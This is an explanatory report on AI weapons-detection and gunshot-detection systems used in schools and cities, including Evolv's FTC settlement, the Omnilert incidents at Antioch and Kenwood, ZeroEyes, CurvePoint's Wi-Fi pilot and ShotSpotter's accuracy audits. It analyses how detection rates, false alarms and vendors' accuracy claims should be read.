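The FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously to file the complaint, which makes two charges of deceptive marketing. The first concerns Evolv's performance claims. The agency alleges that Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings, and that higher settings could detect them more reliably but with a false alarm rate that reached 50%. Its examples of missed weapons include the Utica knife and an off-duty police officer's gun. Harmless items that set off alarms included binders, water bottles and a student's lunchbox. The second charge concerns the NCS4 exercise, which Evolv had advertised as independent validation.

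Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. In a statement carried in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company welcomed the fact that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology" and had obtained no money. Mike Ellenbogen, the interim chief executive, told the BBC that the inquiry was about past marketing language.

This is a fair description of the remedy, since the FTC neither banned the scanner nor called it useless, but a poor one of the complaint. The FTC alleged that the scanner does not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, which is a claim about how well the machine works, even if the legal offense was advertising something better. Because the case settled, no court weighed the evidence, and the FTC's figures remain allegations.

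### What the order requires

The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the terms, which Judge Paul Levenson of the federal court in Massachusetts approved on December 5, 2024. Part I covers claims about weapons detection, harmless items, false alarm rates, screening speed, labor costs, test results and the use of AI. Evolv may make a claim on these subjects if it isn't misleading and the company has reliable evidence, when making it, that it is true. NBC Chicago overstated the restriction by listing these as subjects on which Evolv may make no statements at all.

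Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated this evidence objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. The evidence must also support the claim in light of everything else that is known. This last condition matters most for a company with a mixed test record, because it prevents Evolv from relying on one favorable test while setting aside a worse one.

The order does not require an independent test, so Evolv's own engineers could supply the evidence if they were qualified and objective. Evolv does not have to publish a detection rate or anything else, and the order gives schools no right to find out how many knives the scanner misses. It does give them some protection against false statements on the subject, which the FTC can enforce. Evolv must keep a copy of every advertisement, and FTC staff may pose as customers to check what its salespeople say.

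Part II gave some schools a chance to leave. Evolv had to notify those that had signed contracts between April 1, 2022, and June 30, 2023, and they had 60 days to cancel. The order excluded three groups:

- schools that had tried the scanner for at least 30 days before signing
- buyers of 15 or more units
- schools that added more units over 45 days after first using the scanner

The order gives no reason for the exclusions. Presumably the FTC and Evolv thought that these customers knew what they were buying, and large buyers might have been expected to investigate. That reasoning makes much more sense for false alarms than for missed weapons. After a month of laptops setting off the scanner, any principal would know about the false alarms, but a school could miss several knives during a 30-day pilot and end it more confident in the scanner.

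The brief notice told schools that, according to the FTC, some of Evolv's marketing claims had been misleading, and that they could cancel. It did not mention knives, guns or false alarms, but it linked to information about the case.

### The dispute over canceled contracts

Evolv paid no fine or refunds, largely because the FTC sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this section allows only injunctions against present or future violations. The company presents the lack of a payment as a point in its favor, but it is not evidence of how serious the FTC considered the conduct.

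Two commissioners disagreed over whether the right to cancel also went too far. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) supports the complaint but opposes Part II, the cancellation provision. Holyoak wrote that Evolv's multi-year contracts gave schools no right to cancel, so a school that left early would normally owe the remaining fees. She argued that an order erasing those fees rewrites the contract and works as a refund. Congress allowed the FTC to seek such remedies under Section 19(b), and she argued that it deliberately left them out of Section 13(b). If Part II was lawful, she reasoned, the FTC could also undo the sale of an extended warranty that a dealer had tricked a car buyer into purchasing, and call that an injunction. She doubted the Supreme Court would accept this.

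Ferguson thought Part II lawful but "on the very edge" of the agency's authority. He reasoned that a company that wins a contract by deception and then holds the customer to it is still deceiving the customer, so the violation is ongoing. He found it harder to decide whether the remedy was rescission, the legal term for undoing a contract. Rescission traditionally restores both sides to where they were before they signed, which includes returning the money. Part II only stops Evolv from collecting future fees, so he considered it an ordinary injunction.

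Ferguson's distinction limited what schools could recover. Evolv says its contracts typically run four years. When the notices were due, a school that signed one in April 2022 had about 16 months left, a third of the term, and one that signed in June 2023 had about 30 months left, or five-eighths. Canceling could spare them the payments for those months, but neither could get back what it had already paid for a scanner that, according to the FTC, Evolv had misdescribed. Under Holyoak's reading, both schools would have had to keep paying until their contracts ended. Evolv had agreed to the order and waived any appeal, so no higher court decided which commissioner was right.

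### Lawsuits

Htoo sued in a New York state court in November 2023. His lawyers accuse Evolv and its contractor, Day Automation Systems, of deceiving the school district about what the scanner could do. They also allege that the district bought the scanner without proper research and that school employees and city police did not operate it correctly. Evolv told Louisville Public Media that it was deeply saddened by the attack and had worked with the district to understand it, but would not comment on the case.

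These accusations have different implications for the scanner's accuracy. If the scanner raised no alert, it missed the knife, whatever its operators did. If the operators had set it up badly, part of the blame belongs to them or to whoever trained them. Sworn testimony could clarify what happened, but there is no sign that the case has reached that point. Undark described the case in early 2026 without reporting any ruling or settlement. The known results of the stabbing are therefore the district's change of equipment and the FTC's use of the incident.

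A second case followed a stabbing in March 2025, when a student killed 14-year-old Serenity Baker at a middle school in Killeen, Texas. KXXV's *Wrongful death lawsuit dropped against Killeen ISD, continues against Evolv Technology* reports that her father has dropped his claim against the school district but is still suing Evolv. He alleges that Evolv marketed an unreliable product as a dependable safeguard and that the system was not working at the time. Students are in the same danger when a scanner is out of order as when it misses a weapon, but accuracy figures from staged tests don't include the days when it is down.

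In April 2026 Evolv agreed to pay shareholders $15 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026). The shareholders had accused the company of misleading the market about its main product, its testing, its contracts and its accounts. The payment is about 9% of the maximum damages they estimated. Because the allegations went well beyond detection, the settlement doesn't establish how well the scanner works.

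### Customers who stayed

Evolv's business grew during this period. After the Utica stabbing, Louisville's school district agreed to spend $11.7 million over two years on scanners for all its middle and high schools. Government Technology reported that Baltimore's district signed a four-year, $5.46 million deal in 2024, while the FTC was still investigating. According to the FTC's complaint, more than 800 schools had Express scanners. By early 2026, Evolv was telling Undark that it screened 850,000 people a day in over 1,500 school buildings.

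Evolv added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, and its revenue rose 34% from a year earlier to $43.8 million, but it still lost $9.3 million. More than half of the revenue increase came from equipment sales, which Evolv records at the start of a contract. Annual recurring revenue, which mostly reflects subscriptions, grew by 20% and is probably the better measure of growth in the scanners' use. Evolv also reports that more customers are renewing, though its August announcement gives no renewal rate.

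Some of these customers have found guns. In January 2025 police arrested a student after a loaded gun was found in his backpack, and Undark credits Evolv's technology with the discovery. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Reports Rapid Growth Across Education, Stadium Security* (2025) mentions several more firearms that Evolv says were intercepted at schools. Each find is a success and may have saved a life, but calculating a detection rate would also require a count of the guns that the same scanners missed.

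Renewals have the same limits as evidence that customer trials do. A district that renews after four years presumably finds the lines and false alarms tolerable, which suggests that not every school has had Utica's experience. But a scanner with a poor detection rate could keep its customers almost as easily as one with a good rate. A contract that is still running is weaker evidence than a renewal, because Evolv's customers ordinarily can't cancel.

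Undark reported that there appear to be no independent, peer-reviewed studies of how well commercial AI weapons detection works, in schools or anywhere else. Evolv now promises less than it did in 2021. Alexandra Ozerkis, its chief marketing officer, told the magazine that "nothing is perfect" and that schools should not rely on any single technology for protection.

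## Gun detection by camera and Wi-Fi in schools

A walk-through scanner like Evolv's checks people only at the door where it stands, but vendors of camera software offer to watch the whole building. The software analyzes video from a school's existing security cameras and sends an alert with a picture if it detects a gun in someone's hand. Omnilert, a Virginia company, told Undark that more than 600 schools in 50 districts have its software, Gun Detect. Omnilert's main competitors are ZeroEyes and VOLT AI. CurvePoint, a Pittsburgh start-up, has instead tried to detect hidden guns from the way they disturb Wi-Fi signals.

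School districts like camera software because it creates no queues and needs little new hardware. The school board of Baltimore County, Maryland, approved a $2.66 million contract with Omnilert in August 2023, according to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023). The district had the software in all 165 of its schools by spring 2024. In January 2025, Omnilert's software missed a pistol before a fatal shooting in Nashville, and in October a false alert about a bag of chips in Baltimore County led police to point guns at teenagers.

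### From camera frame to police

The software picks out objects in video frames and labels each one, for example as a person, a dog or a possible gun. It also gives each possible gun a confidence score. According to Matthews (2026) in *What is Omnilalert?*, if the score reaches a set threshold, Omnilert's own monitoring staff look at the picture and decide whether to forward it. School officials then decide whether to involve the police.

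The confidence score, which is easy to misread, reflects how closely an image resembles the guns in the pictures engineers used to build the software. A score of 90% would mean that nine out of ten such alerts are guns only if guns were as common in the school as in those pictures, but guns are extremely rare in schools.

Each stage can lose a real gun or let a harmless object through.

| Stage | How a real gun gets lost | How a false alert survives |
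|---|---|---|
| Camera | The gun is hidden, too far away or out of view | (no alert exists yet) |
| Software | The gun scores below the threshold | A harmless object scores above it |
| Vendor's reviewers | They take the gun for a phone | They are unsure and forward the picture |
| School staff | They cancel a correct alert or see it too late | They validate a false one or pass it on |
| Police | They arrive after the shooting | They arrive expecting a gunman |

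A gun detection system's overall detection rate is the product of the rates at each stage. In a hypothetical example, 60% of gunmen show their weapon to a camera running the software before they fire. The software flags 95% of those guns, the vendor's reviewers forward 95% of the flags, and school staff validate 95% of what they receive. The system then detects 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 51%, of gunmen. The vendor could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 95%, because that is how often the software recognizes a gun in plain view.

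Human review reduces false alarms, but it can't catch a gun that the software misses. A ZeroEyes spokesperson told Undark that the screens in the company's operations center stay "absolutely blank" until the software identifies a gun. This protects students' privacy, but it also means that reviewers see only what the software flags. They can remove alerts but not add them, so at a given threshold, review either lowers the detection rate or leaves it unchanged.

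Schools pay for human reviewers as well as software. Baltimore County allocated $560,000 a year to Omnilert's monitoring service, or about $5.09 per student. An accuracy figure for the software alone therefore describes only part of the product. A figure for the software and reviewers together is also incomplete if it leaves out guns that no camera captured.

### The missed gun at Antioch High School

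On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student walked from a restroom to the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville and fired 10 shots within 17 seconds. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante, wounded another student and then shot himself. Omnilert's system was active but did not detect his pistol.

Blake Mitchell, Omnilert's vice president of marketing, told Undark that the location had cameras, but the gun was "not brandished within the field of view of cameras running visual gun detection." This doesn't rule out that the gun appeared on a camera that wasn't running the software. Omnilert has since advised schools to enable detection on all eligible cameras where feasible, which suggests that some customers had been covering only part of their buildings.

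Even a camera that faces a gunman may capture the gun in too few pixels for software to recognize it. Suppose a camera produces an image 1,920 pixels wide and has a 90-degree field of view. At a distance of 5 meters, the image covers a strip 10 meters wide, so a pistol 20 centimeters long, seen from the side, spans about 38 pixels. At 20 meters, it spans about 10. If the gunman points the pistol at the camera, only its end is visible, perhaps 3 centimeters across, which spans about 6 pixels even at 5 meters. A test in which someone holds a gun sideways near the lens is therefore weak evidence of how well a product would work in a crowded cafeteria.

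Omnilert's software issued no alert about a real threat at Antioch, which is a miss by any measure that matters to students. Omnilert can reasonably say that the software did not fail to recognize a gun it was shown. The incident therefore lowers the detection rate only if the rate covers all guns in the building, rather than just those in clear view.

A faster alert might not have helped much either. Undark reports that the process, from capturing the image to sending officers, is supposed to take under five seconds. If the pistol had first become visible when the student started shooting, an alert five seconds later would have left 12 seconds of gunfire. No officer could have been expected to cross the building in that time. Camera detection can prevent a shooting only if the gunman shows the weapon well before using it.

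Omnilert's marketing was more restrained than Evolv's. In 2023, Conduit Street quoted a description of the company's school safety approach that listed gun detection cameras alongside controlled building access and alarm systems. Omnilert says it designed the technology to identify visible firearms before anyone fires a shot. The word "visible" states the main limitation, but a principal could easily overlook it, and it doesn't specify how far away the cameras can detect a gun or how much of the school they cover.

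Matthews reports that the wounded student sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system in May 2026. The complaint alleges that the system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting, and that Omnilert did not adequately disclose limits involving camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. No court has ruled on these allegations. They are compatible with Omnilert's account, since poor camera placement can leave a gun outside the view of a working system.

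Antioch had no metal detectors. Critics, including former Nashville school board member Fran Bush, think detectors would probably have found the gun. This is plausible for a metal pistol if the student came in through a staffed entrance, but there is no record of a test that would settle it.

### The chip bag at Kenwood High School

On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old football player, was waiting for a ride outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after eating Doritos with three teammates. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

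| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

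*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes the students' complaint, which alleges that at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran toward the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers allegedly ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no weapon. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert."

According to the complaint, the software gave the object in Allen's hand a 90% probability of being a gun, and Omnilert's reviewers looked at the picture and forwarded it. If so, the first two checks failed. The third worked, and the alert was cancelled within two minutes. The police came anyway because the district also sends alerts and cancellations to other staff "for awareness purposes," and one of them acted on the cancelled alert.

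The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported in November 2025 on an investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and zoomed in on the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message. The principal told investigators that they noticed the message only after police had cleared the grounds.

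Sending each alert to more people makes such a mistake more likely. Suppose that twelve people besides the three reviewers receive each alert, and that each has only a one in 10,000 chance of overlooking a cancellation and calling the police. Over 2,000 canceled alerts, the mistake would have 24,000 chances to occur, and the district should expect two or three needless armed responses. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts. It also recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that senior staff and police train twice a year.

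The district told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live. The inspector general could not verify this because the district supplied no attendance logs. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November.

The investigators also disputed the popular account of what triggered the alert. They wrote that Omnilert "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat" and attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand. They described an unidentified item held near the hip or pocket, extending slightly beyond the fingers. Allen had told The Banner that he put the empty bag in his pocket, which fits that description. An Omnilert spokesperson gave more weight to the lighting on the bag. The cause matters for fixing the software, but the alert counts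 as false either way because there was no gun.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none, reasoning that the software analyzes only moving objects, not race or gender. ZeroEyes similarly says that its own product has no risk of bias because it does not use face recognition. Neither argument rules out bias, because software that never receives a person's race as an input can still make more errors with dark skin, for instance if a dark object stands out less clearly against a dark hand. Testing for this would require comparing false alarm rates between groups of students, and The Banner's account of the report mentions no such comparison. Davis also wondered whether the principal would have alerted the police about white students, which a test of the software could not answer.

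### Three percentages and their denominators

Public discussion of Kenwood has mixed up three figures, all of which concern the same district.

| Figure | Who gives it | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Inspector general | Objects that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out | All objects the software flagged |
| Under 1% | Inspector general | Alerts that required notifying the police | Alerts forwarded to the district from November 2023 to November 2025 |
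| More than 99% | The students' lawsuit | Alerts the lawsuit calls false positives | Alerts in the district's schools |

If the first two figures cover the same period, then for every 10,000 objects the software flags, Omnilert's monitoring dismisses 9,600 and forwards 400 to the district. Fewer than four of those 400 require a call to the police. The Banner reports that staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. If that means at least 2,000, the software would have flagged at least 50,000 objects, or nearly 70 a day.

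The 96% is the share of the software's output that reviewers discarded, not an accuracy rate. It might well fall if the software improved, because reviewers would have less to discard. It also doesn't measure how often reviewers discard a real gun. Omnilert could measure that by adding staged footage of guns to the queue without warning its staff.

The lawsuit's figure appears to be derived from the "under 1%" figure. If fewer than one alert in 100 needed the police, more than 99 in 100 did not, and the complaint describes all of those as false positives. Matthews points out that some of these alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. It is reasonable for a camera to flag a replica pistol. An alert on a resource officer's own gun would also be correct and would need no call to the police.

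But a call to the police doesn't prove that there was a gun. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, an Omnilert alert brought officers to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. They moved students and searched the building but found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. A count of alerts that needed the police would include false alarms like this one.

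The lawsuit is therefore roughly right if a threat means a gun that requires a police response, but it may overstate the errors if a threat means anything that looks like a gun. The inspector general's data would also need to record what each object turned out to be. Even then, an alert precision below 1% wouldn't prove that the software is bad at recognizing guns, because guns are so rare in schools, but it does show why the later checks matter so much.

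None of the three figures measures missed guns, and the number of cameras used to detect guns is uncertain. The district puts the number connected to Omnilert at over 7,000, while The Banner, citing the inspector general, gives 9,500. If both figures are correct for the same date, about a quarter of the cameras were not running the software.

### "Operated as designed"

Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed at Kenwood because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. Superintendent Myriam Rogers also defended the program that week, according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*.

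The reply accurately describes the division of labor. Omnilert forwards pictures that might show a gun, and the district decides what to do. District staff made the right decision in two minutes, and the later failures were mainly those of the principal, the resource officer and the procedures they were working under. But a system that forwards hundreds of pictures of harmless objects for each one that needs the police can put students at risk even when it works as designed. Omnilert also supplied one of the human reviews, and according to the complaint, its reviewers failed to stop the picture. The inspector general's finding about the phone display points to a weakness in the alert system as well as in the principal's training, because a worried principal can easily overlook the cancellation.

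Allen and his three teammates sued on November 17, 2026. *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, lists the defendants as Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual school and police officials. The students allege that Omnilert was negligent in providing its service, that the principal sent a screenshot of the alert without checking whether it was still active, and that police stopped and searched them unlawfully. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, quotes the complaint as saying that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts." No court has tested these allegations.

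The complaint contrasts the record with Omnilert's advertising. It says the company promises "reliable 24x7 monitoring" and software that can tell a gun from "inert objects" like phones and tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. Omnilert gave no accuracy figure for the second promise, so it is consistent with almost any error rate. Omnilert told the Baltimore Banner that it was reviewing the lawsuit and was "truly sorry for the fear" the students and their families experienced.

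To win damages from Omnilert, the students have to connect the company's product to what the police did. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, said Omnilert makes "claims of accuracy that don't seem borne out by real-world use" (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). She added that what school officials and police did afterward doesn't necessarily erase the company's negligence. Omnilert's best defense is probably that the alert had been canceled 11 minutes before the principal passed it on.

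The students also want a court order that would stop the county from using Omnilert or similar systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Their lawyers recommend that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and that officers know when a call began with an AI alert. Both steps would be inexpensive. An officer who has heard only of "a suspicious person with a weapon" cannot know that the report came from software whose alerts are usually wrong.

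### ZeroEyes and the 1,000 guns

ZeroEyes sells a similar service and has military and police veterans review detections at its own operations center. The company says its staff can alert police and local security within 3 to 5 seconds of a detection. If the software flags a gun and the staff judge the threat to be valid, they alert the police directly, which saves time when they are right but may leave no second review at the school like the one that caught the Kenwood error.

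ZeroEyes forwards only the alerts that its trained staff have approved, but the staff are sometimes wrong. Undark mentions a clarinet among the harmless items that gun detection systems have mistaken for guns. That alert came from ZeroEyes, so a trained reviewer as well as the software mistook the clarinet for a gun.

In a press release, ZeroEyes (2026) announced more than 1,000 "confirmed real-world firearm detections" since 2023. Its spokesperson described what seems to be the same total to Undark as more than 1,000 "fake and real guns." Flagging fake guns is legitimate, but they aren't firearms, and the company has not published how many of the detections were of real guns.

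The larger problem is that ZeroEyes does not report the number of false alerts or misses alongside the count. The table shows how little can be learned from 1,000 correct alerts alone.

| Invented addition to 1,000 correct alerts | Result |
|---|---|
| 50 false alerts | Alert precision of 95% |
| 9,000 false alerts | Alert precision of 10% |
| 100 misses | Detection rate of 91% |
| 1,000 misses | Detection rate of 50% |

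ZeroEyes could easily publish how many of its alerts are false, because every alert goes through its operations center and customers have every reason to report false ones. It can't readily count the guns it misses, for the same reason that Evolv can't, but staged tests with guns at different distances and angles would give an estimate. The company instead reports that it retained 98% of its customers, which is no better evidence of detection than Evolv's renewals.

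The 1,000 detections show that the product finds guns and gun-like objects in real buildings, which a laboratory result could not show. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world. A Brazilian team that reviewed about 10,500 papers on AI, security and weapon identification found only 13 on computer vision in schools and other public spaces.

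### CurvePoint's Wi-Fi trial at Hempfield

Some districts took an interest in CurvePoint, a spinout of Carnegie Mellon University, because cameras can't see into a backpack. Its system, Wi-AI, uses small sensors near an entrance to measure how people and their belongings change the radio waves around them. An AI model looks for patterns it associates with a weapon, and the system alerts staff by text, email or dashboard. Radio waves pass through cloth, so in principle the system could find a hidden gun and officers could approach the student before anyone draws it.

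The Hempfield Area School District, east of Pittsburgh, installed Wi-AI at five high school doorways in December 2025. Fifteen districts were expected to take part in the pilot, according to *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025). Installation was free, and Hempfield agreed to pay $60,000 a year for the first three years. Skip Smith, CurvePoint's chief executive, said that in laboratory tests the system identified concealed weapons with 95% accuracy and a 4% false positive rate. He acknowledged that people in a real school might carry weapons or use hiding methods that the system had not been trained on. CurvePoint had trained the system to recognize handguns and long guns but not yet knives, and had not tested it on homemade "ghost guns."

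Even if the system had matched those laboratory figures at the school, staff would have had trouble using it. Daniel Castagna, superintendent of the nearby Chartiers Valley district, said that about 1,000 students come through one or two entrances at a typical high school in 20 to 25 minutes. At a false alarm rate of 4%, staff would face a false alert roughly every half minute. If the 95% figure was a detection rate and one student in 10,000 carried a gun on a given day, about one alert in 420 would be for a student carrying a gun. Castagna complained that metal detectors already require staff to search someone every time they go off.

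The system did worse in the field. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that it had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, and raised many false alarms. The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI the high school's primary security system. Mark Holtzman, Hempfield's superintendent, told the Pittsburgh television station WTAE, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much." He gave no figure, so the size of the shortfall is unknown. The press accounts also do not report whether anyone carried test guns past the sensors to check for misses.

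Radio signals behave very differently at a school entrance than in a laboratory because people crowd together, doors open and close, and each backpack holds different metal objects. Smith blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency." He said Hempfield had been a site for testing and evaluation "rather than an operational deployment," and that CurvePoint was not supporting operational use anywhere and had no date for it.

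Castagna had formed a better impression during early testing at Chartiers Valley. He told Reese that he had watched the model get "crisper and more accurate" at telling a pen or an umbrella from a weapon. Both superintendents may have been right, because a model can improve steadily on objects it has already scanned and still fail when hundreds of students bring new ones.

Hempfield's arrangement protected it better than many school contracts would have. Districts were to sign a full contract only if the system met certain performance targets, and Hempfield will get its money back because the program never launched full-time. CurvePoint's chief executive gave both an accuracy figure and a false alarm rate, and warned that the laboratory results might not hold outside the laboratory. Omnilert's advertising and ZeroEyes' count include neither a false alarm rate nor a similar warning.

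The district turned off Wi-AI and kept its OpenGate walk-through detectors, though Holtzman said the district was open to testing CurvePoint's technology again. It had bought 12 of the detectors in 2024 for $114,500, less than CurvePoint's fee for two years. In September 2026 it used $121,000 from a federal grant to add more at its five elementary schools, according to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026). District officials had already planned that purchase in December 2025, about a week after the Wi-Fi sensors went up.

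## ShotSpotter and the 97 percent accuracy figure

Police often can't check a gunshot detector's alert the way guards can check a scanner's by opening a bag. They arrive minutes after the bang, and if nobody is there, they may never learn whether it was a gunshot or a firework. The best-known detector, ShotSpotter, operates in more than 170 cities and is 97% accurate, according to its maker, the California company SoundThinking. City auditors have found that police confirm a shooting after as few as 8% of alerts. Both figures can be correct, because SoundThinking counts an alert with an unknown cause as a success, while the auditors count only confirmed shootings.

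### From microphones to a police dispatch

ShotSpotter's microphones pick up loud, sudden sounds outdoors. The system locates a sound by comparing when it reached each microphone and from what angle, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Sound travels about 340 meters per second, so if one microphone picks up a bang half a second before another, the source was about 170 meters closer to the first. All the points that fit this difference lie on a curve. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the source is where the two cross. Echoes cause errors because a sound that bounces off a building arrives late.

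The same geometry that locates a gunshot also works for a firecracker, so a precise location doesn't show that the sound was a gunshot. Software classifies the sound first. The company says it uses artificial intelligence for this, but its chief executive, Ralph Clark, declined to discuss specifics and called the subject "not really relevant" (Babwin, *Chicago watchdog harshly criticizes ShotSpotter system*, Associated Press, 2021). Employees at a review center then listen to the recording, look at the waveform and decide whether to alert the police. They are supposed to finish within 60 seconds of the sound. In New York, the alert took 43 seconds on average in June 2023, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024).

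### Where the 97% comes from

SoundThinking commissioned a series of audits from Edgeworth Economics, a consulting firm that works largely for companies in litigation, and from Edgeworth's sister company. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023) reports an accuracy of 97.63% for 2022, when ShotSpotter sent police 270,367 alerts, and reports that 0.36% of alerts were false. SoundThinking advertises a false positive rate of 0.5%, but this figure is a share of alerts, so it corresponds to an alert precision above 99%, not to a false alarm rate.

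Edgeworth worked from data that SoundThinking supplied: the number of alerts in each place, the errors that customers had reported, the company's conclusions about those errors, and samples of the monthly scorecards it sends to customers. The audits describe no test shots and no review of recordings or police files. An alert counted as correct unless a police department reported it as false and SoundThinking agreed after its own review.

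Police are also more likely to notice missed shootings than false alerts. If officers find a shooting victim and no alert came, the department knows that ShotSpotter missed the shooting. When officers respond to a false alert, they find no evidence of a shooting and have nothing definite to report. Edgeworth's results fit this pattern. False alerts account for roughly 0.36 points of the 2.37-point error rate, and most of the rest comes from shootings that the system missed, dismissed or put in the wrong place.

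Edgeworth Analytics recognized in its *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) that its result depends on how diligently customers report errors, and it ran several checks. When it removed the 5% and then the 10% of customers who reported least, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. It also recalculated the figure as if these customers had reported as often as the customer at the 5th or 10th percentile. But about nine in ten customers report more than the one at the 10th percentile, so this check still assumed poor reporting. Accuracy was lower in every year without the low reporters, which suggests that more reporting uncovers more errors. Neither audit gives the accuracy among the customers who report most, which would have been a more useful check, although no comparison between customers can reveal errors that all of them overlook.

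People have since repeated the 97% figure as though it came from a test. SoundThinking's *Has ShotSpotter or any of its customers ever tested the system* answers the question in its title with Edgeworth's false positive rate and mentions no test. When the City of Cleveland expanded its use of ShotSpotter, it announced that the audit had confirmed a Pittsburgh study in which the system located 96% of shots within 50 feet. The audit relied on customer complaints, so it can't confirm a figure about location.

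### The same 1,000 alerts with two scores

In an invented example, ShotSpotter sends a city 1,000 alerts. Police find shell casings, a victim or a witness after 100 of them. The department reports another 30 as false, and the company agrees. Nobody knows what caused the remaining 870.

| How to count the 870 unexplained alerts | Correct alerts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All as gunfire | 970 of 1,000 | 97% |
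| Half as gunfire | 535 of 1,000 | 53.5% |
| None as gunfire | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |

The records show only that alert precision is somewhere between 10% and 97%. Better police work would narrow the range from both ends, by confirming some alerts and exposing others as false. (Edgeworth's 97% also counts missed and misplaced shootings as errors, which the example leaves out.)

### What the 90% guarantee covers

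SoundThinking says it guarantees 90% accuracy in its contracts and faces "significant financial penalties" if it falls short, in SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*. New York's contract shows what such a guarantee can mean. ShotSpotter has to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the coverage area and locate it within 25 meters, not counting silenced guns or small-caliber rounds. If it misses the target in a borough in at least two months of a quarter, the police receive a credit worth two weeks of fees for that borough. The New York City Comptroller gives the formula for the monthly score:

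score = alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alerts count as successes in this formula. In February 2022 ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, for a score of 105 ÷ 135, or 78%. Another 165 false alerts would have raised the score to 270 ÷ 300, or 90%. There is no sign that the company ever inflated its alert count, but the formula gives it no incentive to avoid false alerts. In *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024), a reply to a group that campaigns against the product, SoundThinking says the claim that it isn't contractually liable for false alerts is "absolutely false". It may be liable under other contracts, but New York's performance formula doesn't penalize false alerts.

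The formula also counts every alert but counts a missed shooting only if police confirmed it. The Manhattan figures for 2022 total 1,518 alerts and 213 missed or dismissed shootings, which gives a score of 88%. If police confirmed 20% of those alerts, the highest rate in any month that the auditors sampled citywide, ShotSpotter would have caught about 304 confirmed shootings and missed 213, a detection rate of 59%. At the lowest sampled rate, 8%, the detection rate would be 36%.

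These are rough estimates for the borough where the system did worst. ShotSpotter missed its target there in 30 of 41 months up to December 2022. The company blamed noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem. It said it had moved and replaced sensors, and scores rose above 90% in all five boroughs in the first half of 2023.

### Chicago's 9%

Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers report the outcome of each call, and dispatchers record it as a code. The inspector general's staff found 4,556 alerts with codes for crimes that probably involved a gun, such as reckless firearm discharge, armed robbery and homicide. The report gives this as 9.1% of all alerts. That total includes 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome. Among the other 41,830, the share was 10.9%.

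Some of the staff's choices raised this result and others lowered it. They included every homicide, though a few did not involve guns. They left out 766 reports of criminal damage to vehicles or property, some of which may have involved bullet holes. Adding all of them would raise the result from 10.9% to 12.7%. They kept alerts that dispatchers had tagged as duplicates, so one shooting that set off three alerts could count as one success and two failures. About 70% of the recorded outcomes were "other police service," a code that doesn't distinguish a firework from a gunshot that left no trace.

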